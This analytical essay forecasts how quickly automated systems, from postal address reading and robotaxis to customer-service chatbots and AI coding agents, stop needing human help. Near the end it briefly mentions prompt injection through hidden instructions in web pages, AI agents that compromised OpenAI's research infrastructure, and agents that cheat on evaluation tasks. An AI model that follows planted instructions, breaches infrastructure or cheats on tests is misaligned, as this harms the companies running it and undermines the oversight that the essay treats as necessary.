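A chatbot can finish a conversation without human help and still not give the customer what they need. Someone who receives a wrong answer may believe it, give up, or phone the company instead. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that did not exist. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that the airline had to pay the customer $880 after arguing that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot did. Nobody corrected the chatbot during the conversation, so a simple count of human interventions could have recorded the case as automated.

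If a tenth of the cases that Fin closed were not solved, the share of customers still needing help would have been 51% in April 2025 and 32% in August 2026, and the halving time would be 23 months instead of 17. Wrongly counting cases as solved matters more as the resolution rate rises, because there are more closed cases and fewer open ones. Counting customers who come back with the same problem within a week or so would catch some of the unsolved cases.

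Until March 2026, Intercom charged only when Fin resolved a case alone. It now charges for "outcomes", which can include cases where Fin gathers information, takes some action and then hands over to a person because the business using it has set it up that way. Such a handover is reasonable for a disputed payment, for example, where a company may want a person to confirm the decision. But a forecaster who used the number of outcomes to measure autonomy would count these handovers as autonomous, the same mistake that Presto's "non-intervention" rate invited.

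### Klarna's partial return to human staff

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, introduced a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. The company said that within a month the chatbot was handling two-thirds of its customer service conversations and doing the work of 700 people, according to TechSpot. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had put too much weight on cost and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people so that customers could always reach one.

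Klarna's reversal was smaller than many headlines implied. Ivanova reports that the new scheme started with two freelance agents. A spokesperson said Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and, apart from these freelancers, was not replacing employees who left. Klarna also had far more human support than its earlier claims suggested. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped the freelancers would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" Klarna used through outsourcing companies.

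Judging by those numbers, the chatbot's share of the work was probably much lower than its share of conversations. This could happen if most conversations were simple and people handled the harder ones. If "a few thousand" means 2,000 people and the chatbot did the work of another 700, it did about 26% of the total. The estimate is rough, because the two figures come from different dates and the outsourced staff may have had other duties. But it fits Gergely Orosz's report after testing the chatbot. He wrote that it worked "basically as a filter to get to customer support", reciting documents accurately and quickly passing him on to a person.

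Klarna has not published the share of cases that needed a person before and after the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether its intervention rate rose. Siemiatkowski has promised that there will "always" be a person for customers who want one. This could keep the rate above zero, because some customers will ask for a person even when the chatbot could have solved their problem.

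## How fast the need for people fell across the cases

Klarna's missing figures are typical. Only six of the twelve records in the table are good enough to calculate a halving time, and these times range from about six months to six years. None of the companies has shown that its need for people ended. A blank in the table means nobody has published a usable figure.

| Case | What people do | First value | Last value | Halving time | Evidence | People still needed |
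|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Postal Service | Type in addresses | 19 billion images, 1997 | 0.84 billion, 2024 | 6 years | Good: counts over 27 years | Yes |
| Amazon Just Walk Out | Review unclear purchases | 700 reviews per 1,000 sales, 2022 | | | Weak: one disputed figure | Yes, in 2024 |
| Presto Voice | Enter orders | 100% of orders, September 2022 | About 70%, test sites only, December 2023 | | Weak: different restaurants | Yes, in 2023 |
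| Nate | Complete purchases | Nearly 100%, June 2021 (alleged) | | | Weak: no court has tested it | Closed in 2023 |
| Cruise taxis | Give remote advice | One session per 4–5 miles, 2023 | | | Fair: company figure, one date | Closed |
| Waymo taxis | Give remote advice | | At most 1.8 minutes per paid trip, February 2026 | | Fair: a ceiling, not a rate | Yes |
| Waymo test cars | Take over the driving | One disengagement per 1,200 miles, 2015 | One per 19,200 miles, 2025 | 2.5 years | Fair: yearly filings, changing roads | Yes |
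| Tesla taxis | Advise or drive remotely | | | | None published | Yes |
| Baemin robots | Help remotely | Starting level, February 2025 | One-eighth of it, December 2026 | 7 months | Fair: two relative figures | Yes |
| Serve robots | Help remotely | Starting level, early 2025 | 25% lower a quarter later | 7 months | Weak: one quarter | Yes |
| Claude Code, Anthropic staff | Correct, approve, answer | 5.4 interventions per session, August 2025 | 3.3, December 2025 | 6 months | Weak: two averages | Yes |
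| Intercom's Fin | Take over support cases | 46% of cases, April 2025 | 24%, August 2026 | 17 months | Fair: three company figures | Yes |

The units differ too much for an exact ranking. A postal keyer spends a few seconds on an image, while a support case that Fin hands over may take a person an hour.

### Why the range runs from months to years

Much of the spread in halving times comes from the length of the records. The four halving times under 18 months all come from records shorter than two years, while the Postal Service and Waymo's test cars have records of ten years or more. If the need for people halves every six years, a two-year record would show a fall of about 21%, which a company may not think worth announcing.

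Short records also tend to start soon after launch, when a few common problems cause most of the interventions. Cruise's test cars are an extreme case. Electronic Design's *California releases report on Waymo autonomous-vehicle disengagements* gives their 2016 rate as 18.51 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or one every 54 miles. Crowe's (2021) *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* gives the 2020 rate as one every 28,520 miles. The rate therefore halved about nine times in four years, or about every five months. Over the next two years it halved about every 14 months.

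Some of Cruise's early progress may have come from a change in how it counted disengagements. Test software often disengages when it detects a fault, even a harmless one. 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* suggests that companies driving more than about 2,000 miles per disengagement are probably trying to count only the events that matter for safety. Cruise passed that level between 2016 and 2020. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 paper on safety arguments, points out that disengagements may also fall because test drivers come to trust a car more, even if the car is no better.

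The work can also get harder. The Postal Service expected forwarded mail, as well as flats and parcels, to add to its keyers' work, according to its *2001 Comprehensive Statement on Postal Operations*. Waymo fell from first place to seventh in miles per disengagement in 2021, when it moved more of its testing into San Francisco. An analyst quoted by Inside Autonomous Vehicles said, "Not all miles are equal." Baemin's robots, by contrast, have stayed close to one shop.

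The cost of a mistake affects how often a machine should ask for help. Suppose help costs 50 cents and the person always gives the right answer. If a delivery robot's mistake costs $5, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of a mistake is above 10%. If a taxi's mistake costs $50,000, asking is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 1 in 100,000. The same software could therefore need little help in a delivery robot but constant help in a taxi.

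### A constant halving time against a flattening curve

The postal and Waymo records are long enough to test whether a halving time stays constant. The alternative tested here is a curve on which each halving takes twice as long as the one before:

r(t) = r0 / (1 + t/h1)

Here r0 is the starting rate and h1 is the time the first halving takes. The table compares both rules' forecasts with what happened. Both rules were fitted to the same two points in each record (1997 and 2015 for the Postal Service, 2015 and 2019 for Waymo).

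| Forecast | Constant halving time | Flattening curve | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postal images, 2021 | 0.94 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Postal images, 2024 | 0.65 billion | 1.4 billion | 0.84 billion |
| Waymo miles per disengagement, 2020 | 24,000 | 16,200 | 29,900 |
| Waymo miles per disengagement, 2022 | 80,000 | 22,200 | 17,100 |
| Waymo miles per disengagement, 2025 | 480,000 | 31,200 | 19,200 |

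Neither rule is always more accurate. In 2021 the flattening curve looked right for the Postal Service, but three years later the constant halving time was closer. For Waymo, the constant halving time looked right at first, but the flattening curve was closer later.

The sizes of the errors differ more clearly. The flattening curve was never wrong by more than a factor of two, while the constant halving time overestimated Waymo's 2025 result by a factor of 25. Part of that error comes from Waymo's unusually poor first year. A constant halving time fitted to 2016 and 2019 would have predicted 88,000 miles for 2025, which is still more than four times too high. Two records are too few to show which rule is generally better, but they are a reason to calculate both.

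The choice between the two rules matters most when the record is short. Baemin's two published points fit both equally well, but its next halving would take about seven months with a constant halving time and 25 months on the flattening curve.

### Which figures companies publish

Companies have more reason to publish an intervention rate when it is improving. In February 2019 Waymo (2019) announced that its disengagement rate had halved in a year, from 0.18 to 0.09 per 1,000 miles. Claims Journal (2020) reported that a year later, when the rate had improved by only about 15%, Waymo said the measure "does not provide relevant insights" into what its software can do. The criticism was reasonable, and Kyle Vogt of Cruise made a similar one even after his company's miles per disengagement had risen by 134%.

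A company can also avoid creating a record. *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* (Goytia, 2026) reports that Tesla logged no autonomous test miles on California's public roads for six years in a row. Tesla therefore has no series of disengagement figures there.

Analysts add their own bias when they choose which company to follow. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* uses the lowest rate that any manufacturer achieved each year, which fell from 195 disengagements per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. The paper concludes that, on the face of it, regulators could soon tie a required disengagement rate to the crash rate of human drivers. It also lists problems with the data, such as the missing road types.

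Both of those rates match Waymo's. By 2025 Waymo's rate had fallen only to 52, a halving time of 11 years since 2019. Zoox's rate was 16 by then, according to Consumer Watchdog. Someone who compared Waymo's 2019 rate with Zoox's 2025 rate would get a halving time of 2.7 years and might not notice that Waymo had slowed down.

Measuring Zoox from the beginning gives an even faster decline. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) put its rate at about 0.6 disengagements per 1,000 miles for the two years from December 2017. From then to 2025, the rate halved about every 15 months. Nuro's rate, however, more than tripled between 2024 and 2025. All these figures come from the same state's filings, yet the trends differ widely between companies, so a forecaster should choose the companies before looking at their results.

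### Products that closed or still use people

Estimating how long human fallback lasts is a survival problem, like estimating how long patients live after an operation. If a patient is still alive when a study ends, statisticians call the observation censored, because they know only that the patient survived at least that long.

No case has an observed end to human fallback, so the table gives minimum durations for the six products with a clear starting date.

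| Product | First use of people | Last evidence | Fallback lasted at least | Why observation stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postal address keying | 1991 | April 2024 | 33 years | Latest official count |
| Just Walk Out | 2016 | April 2024 | About 8 years | Latest statement from Amazon |
| Nate (alleged) | July 2020 | Mid-2022 | About 2 years | Company closed |
| Presto's own software | September 2022 | December 2023 | 15 months | Latest detailed disclosure |
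| Baemin robots | February 2025 | December 2026 | 22 months | Still running |
| Tesla taxis | June 2025 | December 2026 | 17 months | Still running |

Nate's software still could not do the work without people when the company closed, so the closure does not count as the end of its need for them. Recording "two years" as the time automation took would count a failure as a fast success.

Leaving out the unfinished cases also makes the need for people seem to fall faster than it does, because the slow cases are the ones left out. Suppose ten products launch on the same day and need people for 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 13, 18, 25, 33 and 40 years. After ten years, five no longer need people, and those five took an average of 4.8 years. The average for all ten is 15.3 years.

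A better estimate is the total time all the products have been observed, divided by the number of endings. The five finished products contribute 24 years in total and the other five contribute 10 years each, so the estimate is 74/5 = 14.8 years. This method assumes the chance of ending is the same every year.

The encoding centers' real dates illustrate the same error. USPS counted 30 closures by the end of 2001. If the typical center opened in 1996, the average lifetime of those 30 was between four and five years, but the Salt Lake City center has now lasted more than 30 years.

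Fallback did not end for any product in the table above, so the data can only rule out a high yearly chance of it ending. If that chance is a constant p, the probability of seeing no ending in T years of observation is about e^(−pT), which falls to 5% when p = 3/T. The six products add up to about 47 years, so a chance above 6% a year is unlikely. But the Postal Service supplies 33 of those years. Without it, the data are compatible with any chance up to about 20% a year.

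Two biases affect this estimate in opposite directions. The products drew attention because people were helping them, so a product that soon stopped needing help would be less likely to appear in the table, and the true chance could be higher. But products that need a lot of help may be more likely to close, which removes the slowest cases before anyone can see how long they would have taken.

A company's exit can also change an industry's totals. In the 2023 reporting year, Cruise drove more than 2 million driverless test miles in California and 580,000 with safety drivers, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Mixed Messages on MaaS Market Readiness*. Cruise had stopped its service by the end of that year. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) shows the total for all companies falling from over 9 million miles to 4.5 million.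 Industry averages from before and after Cruise stopped would cover different groups of companies.

### Telephone exchanges, from 1889 to 1978

The automation of telephone exchanges began much earlier and is complete. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) studied how AT&T, which ran most of the American network as the Bell System, replaced these operators. An undertaker in Kansas City invented a mechanical switch in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919 and converted its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978.

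Dial service covered 32% of Bell telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940, so the manual share fell from 68% to 40% in ten years, a rate that would halve it in 13 years. Time's *A. T. & T* reported 1,496,000 automatic telephones at the end of 1925, when Bell had 12.72 million telephones in total. If all the automatic ones were Bell's, the manual share was 88% then and was already halving about every 13 years.

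In 1940 Congress heard a warning that telephone service would be completely mechanised within a few years, but it took 38 years. If the manual share had halved at constant intervals, about 5% of telephones would still have been on manual exchanges in 1978. Instead the share reached zero, because AT&T replaced whole exchanges and eventually converted the last one. A company can't finish postal addresses or traffic situations in the same way, because they don't come in a fixed list.

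The number of telephone operators grew at first, as the number of interventions did at Baemin. The industry had about 140,000 operators in 1920 and nearly 190,000 in 1930, because people made many more calls. AT&T's engineers had forecast that mechanical switching would cut the number of operators by 70–80%, but Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the number in a city fell by about 36% after the city adopted dial service. Many cities had converted only some of their exchanges, and people still handled long-distance calls and enquiries.

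Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the first 30 years of delay partly to the other work operators did, such as timing calls, writing billing tickets and helping confused callers. To replace operators, AT&T needed new handsets, directories and accounting methods. Callers used to ask for an exchange by name, so the company also had to put letters on the dial. As with Amazon's Dash Cart, part of the work moved to customers, and some resented having to dial for themselves.

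The remaining 60 years had more to do with town size. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, and in Feigenbaum and Gross's model the saving from automation does too. An exchange with ten times as many subscribers would therefore save about 100 times as much. By 1940 AT&T had at least partly mechanised 98% of the 50 largest cities in their sample, but only 7% of those outside the largest 500. Santa Catalina Island had about 2,000 people when its exchange was automated.

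Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that AT&T's delay came from being a regulated monopoly with little pressure to cut costs, because regulators let the company raise its rates to pay for new equipment. State-owned telephone services abroad were no faster. Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its service, and Australia took from 1912 to 1991.

### When further improvement stops paying

A similar calculation can explain why human fallback levels off in a single product. Suppose a company can halve its intervention rate by spending K on engineering. It does N jobs a year with r interventions per job, each intervention costs w in wages, and the improvement will stay in use for T years. The project pays for itself only if

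N × (r/2) × w × T > K

The company stops improving the machine when r falls below 2K/(N × w × T).

A hypothetical service handles 100 million jobs a year and needs 80 interventions per 1,000 jobs. Each intervention costs 50 cents, and each improvement lasts three years. Halving the intervention rate saves $6 million the first time, $3 million the second and $1.5 million the third. If each halving costs $2 million, the company stops after two, at 20 interventions per 1,000 jobs. It may stop sooner if later halvings cost more than early ones.

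Growth makes further improvement worthwhile again. If the number of jobs doubled, the third halving would save $3 million and the company would go ahead. Cheap labour makes improvement less worthwhile. At a quarter of the wage, even the first halving would save only $1.5 million, so the company would leave the rate at 80. Kiwibot's $2-an-hour operators and Vogt's remark about remote assistance fit this pattern.

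The Postal Service's incentive has shrunk in the same way. At the 1995 cost of about $30 per 1,000 letters, halving the keyers' work would have saved $285 million a year in 1997, but would save about $13 million today. Yet the number of images fell quickly again after 2021. The Postal Service has not given a reason, but the drop would fit the model if reading software had become cheaper to improve, perhaps because other industries had paid for the research. The need for people may therefore stay level only until the cost of engineering falls.

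The model leaves out reasons to automate other than saving wages, such as the delays that waiting taxis cause. AT&T automated partly because it feared running out of suitable operators. Where such pressures are strong, a company will keep improving the machine even after wage savings alone no longer justify the work.

### Whether automation keeps creating work for people

In *Ghost Work*, a book about people who do hidden online tasks, Gray and Suri (2019) argue that the work will keep returning in new forms, which they call the "paradox of automation's last mile". Once software has mastered a task with human help, engineers give people another at the edge of what software can do. "The finish line moves as people dream of new applications for AI," they write, so nobody can be sure full automation will ever arrive.

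One of Gray and Suri's examples is an identity check at Uber. The company's software compares a driver's selfie with the photo on file, and a driver who has just shaved off his beard may fail. A worker in India then has a few seconds to compare the pictures, a task that did not exist before Uber automated the check. Gray and Suri estimate that such checks affected one in 100 American pickups, or about 13,000 a day.

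The postal case supports part of their argument. Besides their other new tasks, keyers in Salt Lake City have tagged images for AI, according to The Postal Record. But the new tasks did not come close to replacing the work the keyers lost.

New work can also go to different people. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that the loss of operators' jobs did not reduce employment among later groups of young women, because clerical and service jobs grew, including new kinds of work. But a decade later, the operators themselves were more likely to be in lower-paying jobs or out of work. The new jobs did not involve connecting telephone calls, so their growth is evidence about employment and doesn't show how long human fallback lasts.

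Gray and Suri's strongest claim is that the desire to eliminate human labour "always generates new tasks for humans". This is hard to test in general, because any new application can count as evidence for it, but easier to test for a fixed task. In all six records with a halving time, people did less per unit of work at the end than at the beginning, and operators eventually had no part in local telephone calls. The claim is more convincing for a product whose job keeps expanding. Baemin's planned deliveries to apartment doors, for example, could require kinds of human intervention that were never included in the rate that fell so quickly on the pavement.

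## What the record implies for forecasts of unsupervised AI agents

Halving times describe how fast existing products came to depend less on people. Most forecasts of AI agents start instead from ability, usually measured by the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task.

### How METR measures time horizons

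The best-known horizons come from METR, the non-profit whose five-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 Anthropic compared with its own data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
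2. An agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the result. Staff look for runs in which the agent cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people five hours. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster, so the horizon does not mean that a company can leave the agent alone for five hours.

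METR first found that AI models' time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026 it enlarged its test set from 170 tasks to 228 and found that they had doubled faster, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024 (METR 2026). By May even this set was too easy to measure the best models well, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

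The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20 and added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

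The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their level. People had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January set, so the human times for the rest were estimates. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumed human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, but with a doubling every 3.6 months, the error would shift a forecast by only about four months.

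Forecasting is also difficult because a tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human does not always make it harder for an AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones.

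### Why success half the time is not unsupervised use

Suppose a company gives an agent 100 week-long tasks, the length at which it succeeds half the time. About 50 will fail, and someone has to check all 100 because nobody knows in advance which ones.

Agents reach higher success rates only on shorter tasks. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Faulty tasks would also distort the estimate. If one task in 100 were impossible because of a mistake in its instructions, a perfect agent would appear to fail 1% of the time.

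METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. OpenAI has published figures for its own research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) gives the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
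| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures put the 50% horizon at a little under three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. But the growth rates are similar. A curve like METR's, fitted to the four percentages, implies that the length of tasks completed at a given success rate doubled about every three and a half months. Some of that growth may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

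Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that reliability is improving much more slowly. For the same models, Naam finds that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios imply that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own work is about 12 minutes. Naam acknowledges that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible, which would lower the success rate at every length. This matters less for a manager deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised, because real work includes impossible requests that the agent has to recognise.

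### Ord's constant-hazard model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a way to estimate the horizons that METR cannot measure. The model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the time a person would take. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

where T50 is the 50% horizon. Success falls with task length as a radioactive substance decays, so T50 is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length squares the chance of success. An agent that has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

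The horizon for any other success rate p follows by taking logarithms:

Tp = T50 × ln(p)/ln(0.5)

For p = 0.99 this gives T50/69, and for p = 0.999 it gives T50/693. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would therefore be 99% reliable on tasks of about 35 minutes and 99.9% reliable on tasks of about 3.5 minutes.

Ord reasons that a long task is a series of smaller ones, and that failing any of them means failing the whole task. His model fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. It predicted that the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, the measured ratio was 0.25, within the margin of error.

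Later evidence went against a constant hazard rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites fits by Hamilton in which success falls more slowly on long tasks than Ord's model predicts. Ord accepted this in 2026 and wrote that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

Zhao shows that the curve cannot prove that either. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, but half of tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. The average success rate is then 72% on tasks that take one hour and 25% on tasks that take ten. Someone who extrapolated from the 72% using a single constant rate would expect less than 4% at ten hours, and might wrongly conclude from the 25% that agents get more reliable as they go. The average is higher than expected because almost all the successes at ten hours come from the tasks with the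 longer half-life.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao cites an anonymous paper that did this with METR's repeated runs and found that the chance of failure may even rise during a task. That finding depends on the assumption that difficulty is distributed the same way in long and short tasks. Zhao's own experiments cast doubt on a related assumption, that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps alone. When Zhao asked two open models for twice as many steps, their accuracy fell on the steps that both versions shared.

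For a forecast, the shape of the curve matters more than its cause. The table applies several curves to an agent with a 40-hour horizon.

| Curve | 99% horizon |
|---|---|
| Ord's constant hazard | 35 minutes |
| Hamilton's fits for the best models | 2 to 22 minutes |
| METR's curve, if the 80% horizon is 4 to 6 times shorter | 6 to 24 minutes |

Evidence against Ord's model therefore does not strengthen the case for unsupervised use. If success falls more slowly on long tasks than the model predicts while the 50% horizon stays the same, more of the failures must be on short tasks. Ord's factor of 69 is the most optimistic in the table.

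With Ord's factor and a doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon (the length of task an agent completes 99% of the time) would reach an eight-hour working day in early 2028. At the low end of Hamilton's fits, it would take until spring 2029. Both dates apply to tidy tasks like METR's, and an agent that met the standard would still fail one in 100 day-long tasks.

### A forecast from the intervention rate

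The intervention rate allows a separate estimate. Anthropic's staff stepped in 3.3 times per session in December 2025. That rate would have to halve 5.0 times to reach one intervention per ten sessions, and 11.7 times (log2(3.3/0.001)) to reach one per 1,000. The table applies four halving times from the earlier cases, counting from December 2025.

| Halving time | Record it comes from | One per ten sessions | One per 1,000 sessions |
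|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 months | Claude Code, Anthropic staff | 2.4 years (2028) | 5.5 years (2031) |
| 17 months | Intercom's Fin | 7 years (2033) | 17 years (2042) |
| 2.5 years | Waymo's test cars | 13 years (2038) | 29 years (2055) |
| 6 years | US Postal Service | 30 years (2056) | 70 years (2096) |

The top row is the most relevant because it comes from the same product, but it has the shortest record. Part of the fall may also come from staff catching up with the "deployment overhang". OpenAI's figures are closer to the second row. The share of tasks that its agents did not complete alone fell from 77% to 54% for the shorter tasks and from 87% to 65% for the longer ones. Those declines correspond to halving times of 14 and 17 months.

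A constant halving time is itself an optimistic assumption. On the flattening curve, where each halving takes twice as long as the one before, Claude Code's two figures imply one intervention per ten sessions after about 27 years and one per 1,000 after about 2,800. The second estimate is not credible, because two measurements four months apart contain almost no information about a rate 11.7 halvings away.

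Interventions unrelated to the agent's mistakes also set a minimum for the count. If they made up a tenth of the 3.3 interventions per session, the count would level off at about 0.33 per session and never fall to one in ten sessions. Forecasters should therefore count only interventions that correct or unblock the agent.

Longer sessions would delay every date in the table. If the intervention rate for a fixed amount of work halves every 5.6 months, but the amount of work in a session doubles every year, the rate per session halves only every 1/(1/5.6 − 1/12) = 10.5 months. Reaching one intervention per ten sessions would then take 4.4 years instead of 2.4, and reaching one per 1,000 would take ten years instead of 5.5. If the work in a session doubled every 5.6 months, the rate per session would not fall.

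The agents could still be improving under that outcome. A developer who steps in three times during a month-long project gets far more from the agent than one who steps in three times in an hour, but still has to be available. Interventions per session or per day matter for staffing, while interventions per hour of human-equivalent work better measure the software's performance.

### Reasons for a faster decline

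The long halving times in the table for taxis and delivery robots may be poor guides to software agents. A company that fixes a fault in a model can give the fix to every user at once, without building vehicles or mapping streets. Each copy can also benefit from other copies' mistakes.

Agents can also easily retry failed tasks, but retries help less than they would if attempts were independent. Five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would succeed at least once 97% of the time. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the mixed third, so about a third of the tasks would remain unsolved even with unlimited attempts. A person or an automated check must also identify which attempt was right.

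Much of an agent's work is reversible. A developer can undo a bad edit, so an agent can often proceed where a driverless taxi would have to stop for human help. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the tool calls in its February 2026 sample as irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. But at 40 calls a session, that is about one irreversible action every three sessions. A company could require human approval for only those actions.

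Another AI can also do the checking. If an agent gets 10% of its jobs wrong and a checker catches 90% of the errors, only 1% of jobs go out with an error. This amounts to more than three halvings of the error rate as soon as the company installs the checker. The gain is smaller if both models miss the same kinds of errors. If the checker can't detect a fifth of the errors and catches 90% of the rest, 2.8% of jobs go out wrong, which is less than two halvings.

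Finally, AI may speed up its own development. The Rundown AI reports that METR estimated Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, with AI assistance likely explaining most of the gain. If halving times shrank by the same factor, the forecast's 5.5 years would become about three. METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence behind its assessment has several plausible interpretations.

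In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, draw a much stronger conclusion from METR's estimate. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. If they are right, even the fastest row of the table is years too slow.

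Recent forecasts have also been too cautious. Ajeya Cotra of METR made predictions for 2026 on January 14. A month later, in *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, she wrote that her predictions for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

### Reasons for a slower decline

Agents do worst on tasks where nobody can specify success in advance. In one task from METR's November update, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Developers train models largely by rewarding answers that a program can check, and a choice of research direction is harder to check that way.

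Tests of ordinary office work gave a similar result. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own research group, such as graphic design and project planning. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the group's marking criteria. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the newest two, met the standard expected of an employee.

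Performance can vary widely even within one job. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents failed on three quarters of complex inference coding but succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs. An employer can stop supervising the agent's checks long before its coding, so a single average is a poor guide to either.

Unlike postal keyers, AI agents face attackers, who can hide instructions in a web page or email in the hope that an agent will follow them. If an agent mishandles one page in a million, ordinary browsing may never reveal the fault, but an attacker who finds it can put the same text on thousands of pages. A failure rate measured on ordinary work therefore does not apply when someone is trying to cause failures.

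Liability can keep a person involved even after the software can work without one. The airline whose chatbot invented a refund policy had to pay the customer and could not shift the blame to the chatbot. A bank or hospital that is liable for its software's decisions may want a named employee to sign off on them, and each sign-off counts as an intervention even when the employee changes nothing.

Copying improvements instantly to every agent can also copy faults. Anthropic's main internal platform was running about 30,000 agents at a time in August. If a faulty update made each of them need five minutes of human help, that would create 2,500 hours of work at once. Even if the average intervention rate over the year were very low, the company would still need a plan for that day, as Waymo did during the San Francisco power cut.

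According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, on July 20 OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. One kind of training on its latest models intended for release stayed paused for two weeks. Such incidents can lead a company to restore supervision it had removed.

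### Karpathy's "march of nines"

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's computer vision work on Autopilot for about five years. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described the slow progress from a demonstration to a product as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. In Karpathy's experience, each nine takes about as much work as the one before. He expected useful agents to take about a decade to mature.

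Karpathy recalled that Tesla had gained two or three nines in five years. Each nine is a tenfold cut in failures, or 3.32 halvings, so his estimate implies that failures halved every six to nine months. That rate is close to the fast end of the record, although his warning is usually taken as a case for slow progress. At Tesla's pace, going from 3.3 interventions per session to one per 1,000 sessions would require about three and a half nines and take six to nine years.

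His rule could be wrong in either direction. Even if each nine takes the same amount of work, it may not take the same amount of time, because a company can add engineers or, increasingly, agents. In Ord's model, each nine beyond the second makes the tasks an agent can complete at that reliability ten times shorter. Recovering the lost length took about two years when horizons doubled every seven months, but takes only one year when they double every 3.6 months. But Waymo's disengagement record barely improved after 2022, so later nines can also take longer than early ones.

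### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton, argued more broadly for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Better models speed up invention, but adoption depends on changing how institutions work and proving that a product is safe. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity. They also expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of directing and monitoring AI, so they see supervision as a lasting kind of work.

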